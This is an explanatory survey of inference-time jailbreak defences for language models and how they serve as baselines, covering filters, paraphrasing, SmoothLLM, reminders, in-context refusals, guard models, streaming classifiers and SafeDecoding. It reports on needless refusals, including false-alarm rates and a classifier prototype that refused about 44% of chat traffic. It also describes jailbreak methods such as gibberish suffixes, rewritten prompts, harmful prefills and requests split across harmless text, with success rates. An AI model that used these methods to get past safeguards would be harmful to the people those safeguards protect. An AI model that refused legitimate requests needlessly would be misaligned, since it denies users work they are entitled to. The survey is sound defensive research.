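# Inference-time safety methods for language models and their use as baselines

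## How a language model writes an answer, and where a safety method can intervene

Inference-time safety methods reduce harmful answers from a language model while it is in use, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). Some add a reminder to the user's request, some change how the model chooses words as it writes, and others have a second model check the finished text. Researchers published many of the best-known methods in 2023 and 2024. They still run them as baselines in papers on newer defences, so that readers can compare results obtained under the same conditions. These newer defences include self-correcting ones, in which a model stops, retracts or rewrites its own answer once it turns harmful.

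All of these methods depend on the way a language model produces text, which is one small step at a time.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a maximum length.

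The probabilities come from raw scores, known as logits. The softmax function converts them:

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer written so far, $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 2 to the middle score would raise that token's probability to about 0.71, making it the most likely. A modest change to the scores can therefore change the next word, and several safety methods work this way.

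Decoding picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after excluding the least likely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, which Columbia University's *Lec 10* describes as by far the most popular method of this sort, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.75, only "all" and "the" would remain in the example above, with rescaled probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. The temperature setting divides every score before the softmax step. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even.

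Testers should record these settings. Greedy decoding gives almost the same answer each time, but with sampling a model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next.

Chat models also process a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. A chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, usually comes first, followed by the user's message. The assistant header, a short run of tokens that marks the start of the model's reply, comes next. Without this header, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

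Developers can also place text, called a prefill, after the header, and the model continues from there. In an ordinary use described by Hugging Face, a developer who wants a reply in the JSON data format supplies the first few characters of a JSON record, and the model completes it.

### Refusals and shallow alignment

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. This base model can continue a passage but has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers then train it on example answers and with rewards for preferred answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

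Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the token probabilities of several models under such attacks. The opening words of a refusal were still among the most likely tokens, but words that begin a compliant answer were more likely. Whether an attack succeeds can therefore depend on the first one or two tokens chosen.

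Qi and colleagues showed that the first few words of a reply strongly affect whether the model gives a harmful answer. They prefilled the replies of base models, which had no safety training, with the start of a refusal. Without the prefill, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. When the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to start its replies with a refusal.

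To see whether safety-trained models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, position by position, along a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment. Its practical consequence appears when the opening of an answer is already harmful. As they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR), meaning the share of attempts that the judge scored as harmful, rose from near zero to over 50%.

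Part of the explanation is that people who write example answers for training do not normally begin to help with something harmful and then refuse halfway through. When training instead rewards the model's own answers, a model that has learnt to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what it would write after one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a cause that lies in next-token prediction itself, a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of answer it has begun. Lyu and colleagues measured this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two base Llama models, the probability of the next token in the given text rose sharply after the first positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike. This weakens the training signal on later tokens. In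 ordinary training on example answers, it follows from the softmax formula that the upward push on the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word at 0.10 gets a push of 0.90, while a later word at 0.95, which follows almost automatically from the opening, gets 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version for a model that becomes nearly certain of each later token. The probabilities they measured levelled off at around 0.5, so the proof is more reliable about the direction of the effect than about its size.

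In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also find that the training signal is weaker at later positions, but for a somewhat different reason. Early tokens influence every prediction after them, so they receive signal from many positions, while a late token affects little beyond its own prediction.

Newer models still have the problem that Qi and colleagues found. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, report that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method aimed mainly at harmful prompts. The method lowered the average ASR from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, but the ASR for Llama3-8B stayed above 83%. *ShallowDefend*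 (October 2026) still described the alignment of current models as shallow.

Outside testers cannot always check this on a closed model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if they contain a prefill or set the temperature, top-p or top-k. Testers who need these controls for a comparison have to use a model that offers them, often one with downloadable weights.

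### Where a defence can act

A user asks, "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" The request is harmless, but a crude filter might flag the word "kill". A defence can act at several points as the system handles the request.

**The prompt.** Before the model reads the question, an input guard can classify it as safe or unsafe. A keyword filter might block the question because it contains "kill", but a good guard model, a separate model trained to classify such text, should let it through. Other methods change the prompt, for example by rewording the question or adding a system prompt reminder to answer responsibly. As Jurafsky and Martin note, prompting changes the context and the network's activity, but not its weights.

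**The token probabilities.** The model now assigns a probability to each candidate for the first word. "To" or "Press" might be the most likely, with "I", the start of "I cannot", less likely. A decoding method adjusts these probabilities before the model picks a word. SafeDecoding, for instance, uses a second, safety-tuned copy of the model to favour refusal words at the start of an answer to a harmful request. The request in this example is harmless, so the adjustment should leave "To" or "Press" as the most likely word. Otherwise the user gets a needless refusal.

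To compute its scores, the model passes each token through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A safety method can read these numbers with a small classifier or change them to steer the answer. Zhang and colleagues inserted a copy of the assistant header partway through answers and read the hidden states there. A simple classifier using those states distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy, far better than one using the hidden state of the last written token.

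**The unfinished answer.** About forty tokens in, the reply is explaining how to open the task manager, so "kill" clearly refers to software. That could only be guessed from the prompt alone. A checker can read the partial text and either let it continue or stop it. The drawback is that the user may see part of a harmful answer before the checker stops it.

After the model finishes its answer, an output guard can read the question and answer together and block the exchange, and a second model can revise the text. A check at this stage has the most evidence to use, but Zhang and colleagues point out that harmful content may reach the user before the check is complete.

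*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, one of which is training. The table lists the other five next to the points above, along with the access each kind of method needs.

| Point of intervention | Stage in Luo and Han | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Input guard; input modification | Text of the request |
| Token probabilities | Inference | Scores of candidate tokens at each step |
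| Internal states | Inference | Hidden states, which usually means the weights |
| Unfinished answer | No separate stage | Text as it appears, and a way to stop it |
| Finished answer | Output refinement; output guard | Complete text |

Deployed systems combine several of these methods. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds of refusal: errors returned by checks on the input, classifiers stopping an answer while it is being sent, and refusals the model writes. Anyone who counts refusals through such a service should record which kind occurred, so that they don't attribute a filter's refusals to the model.

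### How retraining differs

Retraining changes the weights, so most of the work happens before the model is deployed. An inference-time method usually adds some computation to every request, but the operator can restore the original model by switching the method off.

Bach and colleagues first intervened during decoding. At each step of an answer, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model rated more highly than the safety-trained model did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general tests moved by no more than a point or two, but the score on ToxiGen, a toxic-language test, dropped from 53.3 to 48.6. The procedure also required a second model in memory and extra computation for every token. They considered this too demanding for wide use, so they went on to build the same correction into the weights.

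Some self-correcting defences train the model, for example on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. Others leave the model unchanged and run a check beside it. A fair comparison has to count both the training that the first kind needs and the extra computation that the second kind needs whenever the model is used.

### What a baseline is

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline as a model used as a reference point for judging another model, which helps developers set the minimum performance a new model must reach to be useful. Three kinds of baseline matter for safety methods.

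An **undefended model** is the same model, given the same requests, with the new method switched off. It shows how much harm there was to prevent and how many harmless requests the model refuses anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an undefended Gemma 2 model refused 14.0% of the prompts in XSTest, a set used to detect needless refusals, and those refusals should not be attributed to a defence. Zhang and colleagues call the undefended model the "base model" although it has had safety training, while Qi and colleagues use "base model" for a model that has had none.

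A **matched-training control** is a model trained on the same data as the new one, but without the feature under test. Suppose a team trains a model on several thousand refusals and also teaches it to retract harmful sentences. If it then gives fewer harmful answers, the refusals alone may explain the drop. To tell whether retraction helped, the team needs to compare this model with one trained on the same refusals but not taught to retract.

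A **published method** is a defence from earlier work, run again on the same model and requests. It shows whether the new method improves on what was already available. With harmful prefills of 500 tokens from the AdvBench dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that the undefended Gemma 2 model refused 0.4% of the time. With an older method, in which the model judges its own previous response, it refused 99.2% of the time. A new defence that reached 100% would improve on the undefended model by almost 100 percentage points but on the older method by less than one.

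A tester first needs to know how each method works and what access it requires, because a method that reads hidden states cannot run on a service that returns only text.

Next, the tester should choose the measurements before seeing any results. Luo and Han gave the open model Vicuna harmful requests with no jailbreak added, and counted a request as successful if any attempt drew a harmful answer. For the same model and requests, the success rate rose from 58% with 5 attempts per request to 98% with 80.

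It makes sense to choose the baselines and reproduce them only after that, on the same model and with the same number of attempts. The comparison comes last, and it may well produce no overall winner. Luo and Han tested 15 defences against a common set of rules and found that none was best everywhere.

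## Methods that change the prompt or check the answer

The methods in this section act on the model's input or output text without changing the model itself, so many of them also work on models available only through an online service. Most of the older methods date from 2023, when researchers were mainly responding to two kinds of attack. In a suffix attack, a program searches for a string, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. In a rewriting attack, a second language model rewords the request until the target model complies, and the result reads like ordinary English. Several of the early methods stopped most suffix attacks but were much less effective against rewriting attacks.

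### Filtering and rewriting the request

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that consist of improbable text. It averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gives the prompt's tokens. A prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens passes if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) < T,$$

where $T$ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the perplexity.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of an ordinary prompt probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.92, which average 1.38. If four gibberish tokens each have a probability of 0.001, their average is 6.91. With a threshold $T$ of 4, the filter passes the ordinary prompt and rejects the gibberish. A short gibberish suffix can still pass if the request before it is long. Thirty tokens that average 1.38, followed by ten that average 6.91, have an overall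 average of 2.76, which is below $T$. A windowed filter would catch the last ten tokens because it scores short stretches separately.

The tester has to choose the scoring model, the threshold and the window length. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues used ten-token windows in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) and set each threshold to the highest score among the harmful requests in AdvBench. Harmful requests in ordinary English therefore always passed, because the filter measures how unusual the text is, not how harmful. Against suffix attacks on five models, the plain filter let through at most 1% of the prompts, and the windowed filter let through none. When the attack also searched for fluent text, almost all of its prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

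False alarms were the bigger problem. On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the plain filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, rising to 16.2% for the windowed filter with the Guanaco model. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false alarms to reject flagged prompts outright and suggested sending those prompts to another defence. The filter is also weak against attacks written in normal language. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that perplexity filters easily isolate suffix attacks but are less effective against other kinds.

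**Paraphrasing** uses another language model to reword the request, and the defended model reads only the new version. This usually removes a gibberish suffix. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 100 tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna-7B and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco-7B. Without any suffix, the same harmful requests succeeded 5% and 31% of the time, so paraphrasing had removed nearly all of the attack's effect. On Alpaca-7B, which complied with 95% of harmful requests without a suffix, the ASR fell only from 96% to 88%, and part of that drop came from GPT-3.5 refusing to paraphrase.

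Answer quality on AlpacaEval fell by roughly 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco. One reason is that the paraphraser occasionally answered the request instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. A limit of 100 tokens would also cut long requests short, so testing only short requests would miss some of the damage. An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can bypass the method, as Jain and colleagues confirmed using Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser.

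**Retokenization** keeps the prompt's wording but changes how the tokenizer splits it into tokens, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Tokenizers build tokens by merging shorter pieces, and this method skips a random share of the merges. The share ranges from 0, which gives the usual tokens, to 1, which gives single characters.

A share of 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco, where it cut the ASR of suffix attacks to 52%, from 79% on Vicuna and 95% on Guanaco. On Falcon-7B, the ASR rose from 70% to 78%. The method also made Vicuna comply with more harmful requests when there was no attack, raising their success rate from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models are bad at refusing once the normal tokenization is disrupted. Testing only attacked prompts would miss this increase, so the test set should also include plain harmful requests. The method also requires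 control over the tokenizer, which a service that accepts only text does not offer.

### Voting over altered copies

Gibberish suffixes stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, built a defence on this observation:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting a block.
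2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer as harmful or safe.
4. If the share of harmful answers exceeds a margin γ, normally one half, return one of the harmful answers at random. Otherwise return one of the safe answers.

The last step means that the vote can also go wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an altered copy draws a safe answer. If the copies are independent and γ is one half, the probability that the user receives a safe answer is

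$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Voting helps only if changing characters breaks the attack more than half the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, a single copy gives a safe answer 80% of the time, and voting over ten copies raises this to 99.4%. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, voting over ten copies lowers the rate from 30% to 15%.

Without a defense, suffix attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at scattered positions. With only two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, Vicuna's rate fell to 13.9%. Against rewriting attacks, which do not depend on exact characters, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

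Every request requires N answers and N judgements. Typos also make ordinary tasks harder. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes this trade-off as unfavourable and proposes changes that keep the meaning of the prompt.

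Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that returns the model's answer to the unaltered prompt if the vote comes out safe. They report similar protection and no loss on an instruction-following test. Taken literally, though, this rule means an attacker would get the answer to the attacked prompt whenever the vote on the altered copies came out safe. Anyone using the variant as a baseline should check what the released code does.

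The judge can also distort the result. With few copies and 20% of the characters changed, the measured attack success rate sometimes rose because the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and common judges count such a reply as a successful attack. Testers should read a sample of the answers and score the experiment with a different judge from the one inside the defence.

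### Reminders and examples in the prompt

A developer can add text around the request without changing it. Self-Reminder instructs the model, both before and after the request, to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*; some papers cite an earlier version as Wu et al. (2023).

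The method has two settings, the reminder's wording and its position. Xie and colleagues found that reminders both before and after the request worked better than one alone, and that a single reminder worked better before the request than after it. A praising tone worked slightly better than a neutral or warning one.

The self-reminder evaluation used 580 test cases, which combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful instructions, and ran each case five times. The average attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on ChatGPT, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama 2. ChatGPT's starting rate is high partly because the evaluation included only prompts that had succeeded against it more than 20% of the time. The rate for Vicuna, whose training had put little emphasis on safety, fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. A reminder depends on the model having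 already learnt to refuse. A multi-step attempt to extract email addresses from ChatGPT still succeeded 80.0% of the time with the reminder, down from 93.2% without it.

Self-Reminder barely changed scores on most standard language tasks. The largest drop was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the reminder pushed the model towards the cautious answer "neutral". The reminder also lengthened some replies with remarks about being a responsible AI. These tasks contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of needless refusals. Self-Reminder is still used as a baseline. For example, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) ran it on models that fill in masked tokens in parallel in *Beyond the Prompt*.

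In-context defence (ICD) gives the model examples of refusals to imitate. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, at the start of the conversation. They collected the refusals by giving a model the requests with no attack added. The developer chooses which examples to use and how many, and can reuse them for every user.

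Their mathematical argument treats the model's answers as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight $\lambda$, and a safe one. Each refusal in the prompt makes the safe distribution count for more. To bring the expected harm within $\epsilon$ of the safe distribution's level, it is enough to show $k$ refusals, where

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

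$\Delta$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a refusal is under the safe distribution than under the harmful one. For illustration, if $\Delta$ is 2, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the bound is 1.9, so two examples would be enough. The proof also assumes that the earlier conversation changes only the weights of the two distributions, not the distributions themselves, which may not hold for a real model.

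Wei and colleagues tested ICD on AdvBench with rewriting attacks and with suffixes they had found on other models. The table shows the ASR for two of the four models.

| Defence | Suffix attack, Vicuna | Suffix attack, Llama 2 | Rewriting attack, Vicuna | Rewriting attack, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 21% | 59% | 26% |
| Self-Reminder | 39% | 14% | 50% | 25% |
| ICD, one example | 12% | 0% | 51% | 16% |
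| ICD, two examples | 4% | 0% | 48% | 2% |

With two examples, ICD nearly stopped the suffix attacks on these models, but almost half of the rewriting attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. ICD was also weaker when the attacking program could account for the examples, reducing the average success rate of suffix attacks from 65% to 40%.

The comparison with Self-Reminder may be unfair. Wei and colleagues describe Self-Reminder as an instruction in the system message. If they left out the closing reminder, they tested a weaker form than the one Xie and colleagues recommend.

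ICD added at most 2% to the running time and hardly changed scores on general benchmarks. Wei and colleagues conclude that it avoids the false alarms that filters produce, but neither of their two benchmarks was designed to measure needless refusals. The example requests came from AdvBench, as did the test requests, so a replication would need to keep the two sets separate.

### Checking the finished answer

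Self-Examination, which its creators call LLM Self Defense, checks the answer after it is complete. The system sends the answer to a language model in a new prompt, with a question about whether the text is harmful, and withholds the answer if the reply is yes. The checker can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one, and its prompt does not include the original request.

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 whether answers were harmful, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. Both models detected 98% of their own harmful answers when the question came after the text. The position of the question mattered most for false alarms. When it came first, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including replies to requests such as how to open a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end cut this to 9%. On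 GPT-3.5's harmless answers, the same change cut Llama 2's false alarms from 80% to 38%, still far too many for ordinary use. GPT-3.5 produced no false alarms when it was the checker.

Phute and colleagues concluded that the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0", but the test was small and fairly easy. A detection rate of 98% means 49 out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. They selected explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 by hand and could not get a suffix attack to work, so the results do not cover suffix attacks. They also sorted the checker's replies into yes and no by hand, because Llama 2 did not always follow the format. An automated version needs a rule for unclear replies, and that rule can change both the ASR and the over-refusal rate.

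Guard models check a request, or a request and its answer together, for content that should be blocked. Two common ones are Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, and WildGuard, from 2024. Luo and Han use Llama Guard on request–answer pairs, and WildGuard on both pairs and requests alone. The tester has to decide which text to give the guard, which categories of content to block and, if the guard returns a score, where to set the threshold.

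A guard that reads only the request cannot detect whether the model refused, and one that reads only the answer may fail to identify what a coded word refers to. Combining guards helps but adds false alarms. In Luo and Han's combinations, any single guard can block the exchange, so if two guards each flag 1% of harmless requests with no overlap, the combination flags 2%.

Asking a general model whether text is harmful can be at least as robust as using a trained guard model. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024), Llama Guard and several moderation services failed on text with adversarial suffixes, while self-evaluation remained effective. The paper also acknowledges that self-evaluation can be attacked.

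### Checking the answer as it streams

Checking a finished answer makes the user wait, because the system cannot show any of the answer until the check is complete. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write, even before the check. Most chat services instead stream the answer, displaying each piece as the model writes it. A streaming classifier checks the text as it appears.

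*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such classifier, from Anthropic. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system ends the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. Users keep whatever they have already seen, so the delay between the flag and the stop matters. In one test, an error in the surrounding software let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which Sharma and colleagues first mistook for a successful attack on the classifier. Testers should therefore save the text that reached the user as well as the classifier's decision.

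Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, since one high score is enough to end an answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce this risk by averaging scores over neighbouring tokens. Suppose a positive score means harmful and four tokens in a row score −3, −3, 5 and −3. The third token alone would stop the answer, but the average is −1, so the answer continues. They trained with a 16-token window and used a running average at inference.

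Training has a related difficulty because each example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If half of the answers with a certain opening turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues weight each position $t$ in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful answer then add almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

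### Classifiers for deployed systems

Anthropic built these classifiers mainly to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model without safety training to generate example requests and answers from it. They then added translations, rewordings and automatically generated attacks to these examples, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers.

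The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to look for one against a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their reports showed the prototype answering all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

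They then trained smaller classifiers on a constitution for chemical weapons, with many more examples of permitted content. In automated tests, these cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The automated tests used a fixed set of attacks, which is easier to withstand than attackers who keep adapting.

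Further testing showed how attackers could get around separate classifiers for requests and answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe requests that attackers had broken up across harmless-looking text, and answers in coded language that made sense only next to the request. They responded with three changes:

- An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request. This used 50% more computing power than the earlier pair.
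- In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, and not for signs of a jailbreak.
- In the production version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's own hidden states. It costs almost nothing, because the model computes those states anyway, and it sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier. The two scores then decide together.

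The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (earlier classifiers = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
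| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute overheads are relative to the earlier classifiers, not the protected model. If those classifiers added about as much as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the production version would add less than 1%, which is the clearest gain in the table.

The reduction in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier system had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two-stage cascade refused less often than the production version.

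It is also unclear which system is most robust. The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, about 0.005 per thousand attempts. But that rate is based on only one success, and its 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.028, above the earlier classifiers' rate of 0.019. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed partway through. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the production version. None had found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme later broke the cascade with automated tools and considerable effort.

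Other researchers cannot rebuild these systems exactly as baselines, because Sharma and colleagues withheld some details for security reasons.

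## Methods that change the choice of the next token

Unlike reminders, filters and guard models, decoding methods directly adjust the model's token probabilities, so in practice the operator usually has to run the model. Refusal words often remain among the most likely tokens even when a jailbreak succeeds, so a moderate adjustment can be enough to rank one of them first.

### How SafeDecoding works

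SafeDecoding gets this push from a more cautious copy of the model, called the expert. Xu and colleagues build and use it as follows:

1. Give the original model 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, twice each, and keep only the answers that GPT-4 identifies as explicit refusals. This yields at most 72 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. This takes less than a minute.
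3. When a user's request arrives, run both models on it. Take the k most likely tokens from each, and increase k until the two lists share at least c tokens. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
4. Compute a new value for each candidate from its two probabilities.
5. Rescale the values so that they add up to 1, and pick a token. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the answer has m tokens, then let the original model write the rest alone.

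The rule in step 4 is

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability for token $x$, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. At 0 the result is the original model, and at 1 it is the expert. Above 1, the rule goes past the expert and exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. Xu and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 3, which makes the rule $3p' - 2p$. They set m to 2 and c to 5, with greedy decoding.

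The expert learns from the model's own refusals because fine-tuning on a public dataset would shift its wording away from the original model's. The two models' lists of likely tokens would then match poorly, and the shared tokens might not make grammatical sentences. Limiting the method to the first two tokens saves time and keeps the model from becoming too cautious. Xu and colleagues reasoned that controlling the start of a response may be enough if attackers only need to make the model begin by agreeing.

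The probabilities in this table are invented. The first request is harmful and comes with a jailbreak, and the second is the harmless question about killing a frozen program. For each request, both models have the same five most likely tokens, so k stops at 5.

| Request | First token | Original, p | Expert, p′ | 3p′ − 2p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.03 | −1.31 |
| Harmful | "I" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
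| Harmful | "Here" | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| Harmful | "Sorry" | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Harmful | "As" | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Harmless | "To" | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Harmless | "Press" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | "You" | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | "If" | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | "I" | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

For the harmful request, "I" becomes more likely than "Sure". The second step works the same way and might add "cannot". The original model then continues by itself. For the harmless request, "To" remains the most likely token, and the user gets an answer.

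An expert slightly more sensitive to the word "kill" could reverse this result, though. If it gave "I" a probability of 0.20 and "To" 0.50, the rule would give "I" a value of 0.56 and "To" only 0.30. The user would then probably get a refusal, even though both models gave "To" the higher probability. The rule can reverse an ordering that both models share only when $\alpha$ is above 1.

### What happens to negative values

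"Sure" and "Here" have negative values in the table, which cannot be probabilities. With an $\alpha$ of 3, this happens whenever the expert's probability for a token is less than two-thirds of the original model's. Xu and colleagues say only that they normalise the values to add up to 1, but dividing by the total does not solve the problem. In the harmful example, the total is 0.95, so "I" would get a "probability" of 2.05. If the expert gave the shared tokens less than two-thirds of their combined probability under the original model, the total would be negative, and dividing by it would reverse the ranking.

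Two simple ways of handling the negative values give different results. Setting them to zero before rescaling gives "I" a probability of 0.82, "Sorry" 0.13 and "As" 0.06, and rules out "Sure" and "Here". *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions softmax as one way to normalise the values. In this example, softmax would give "I" 0.66 and "Sure" and "Here" 0.11 between them, so about one answer in nine would still begin by complying.

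With greedy decoding, both repairs give "I", so the choice between them does not affect a test that uses the original settings. It does matter with sampling, so anyone who runs SafeDecoding that way should check how the released code treats negative values and report it with the other settings.

### The original experiment

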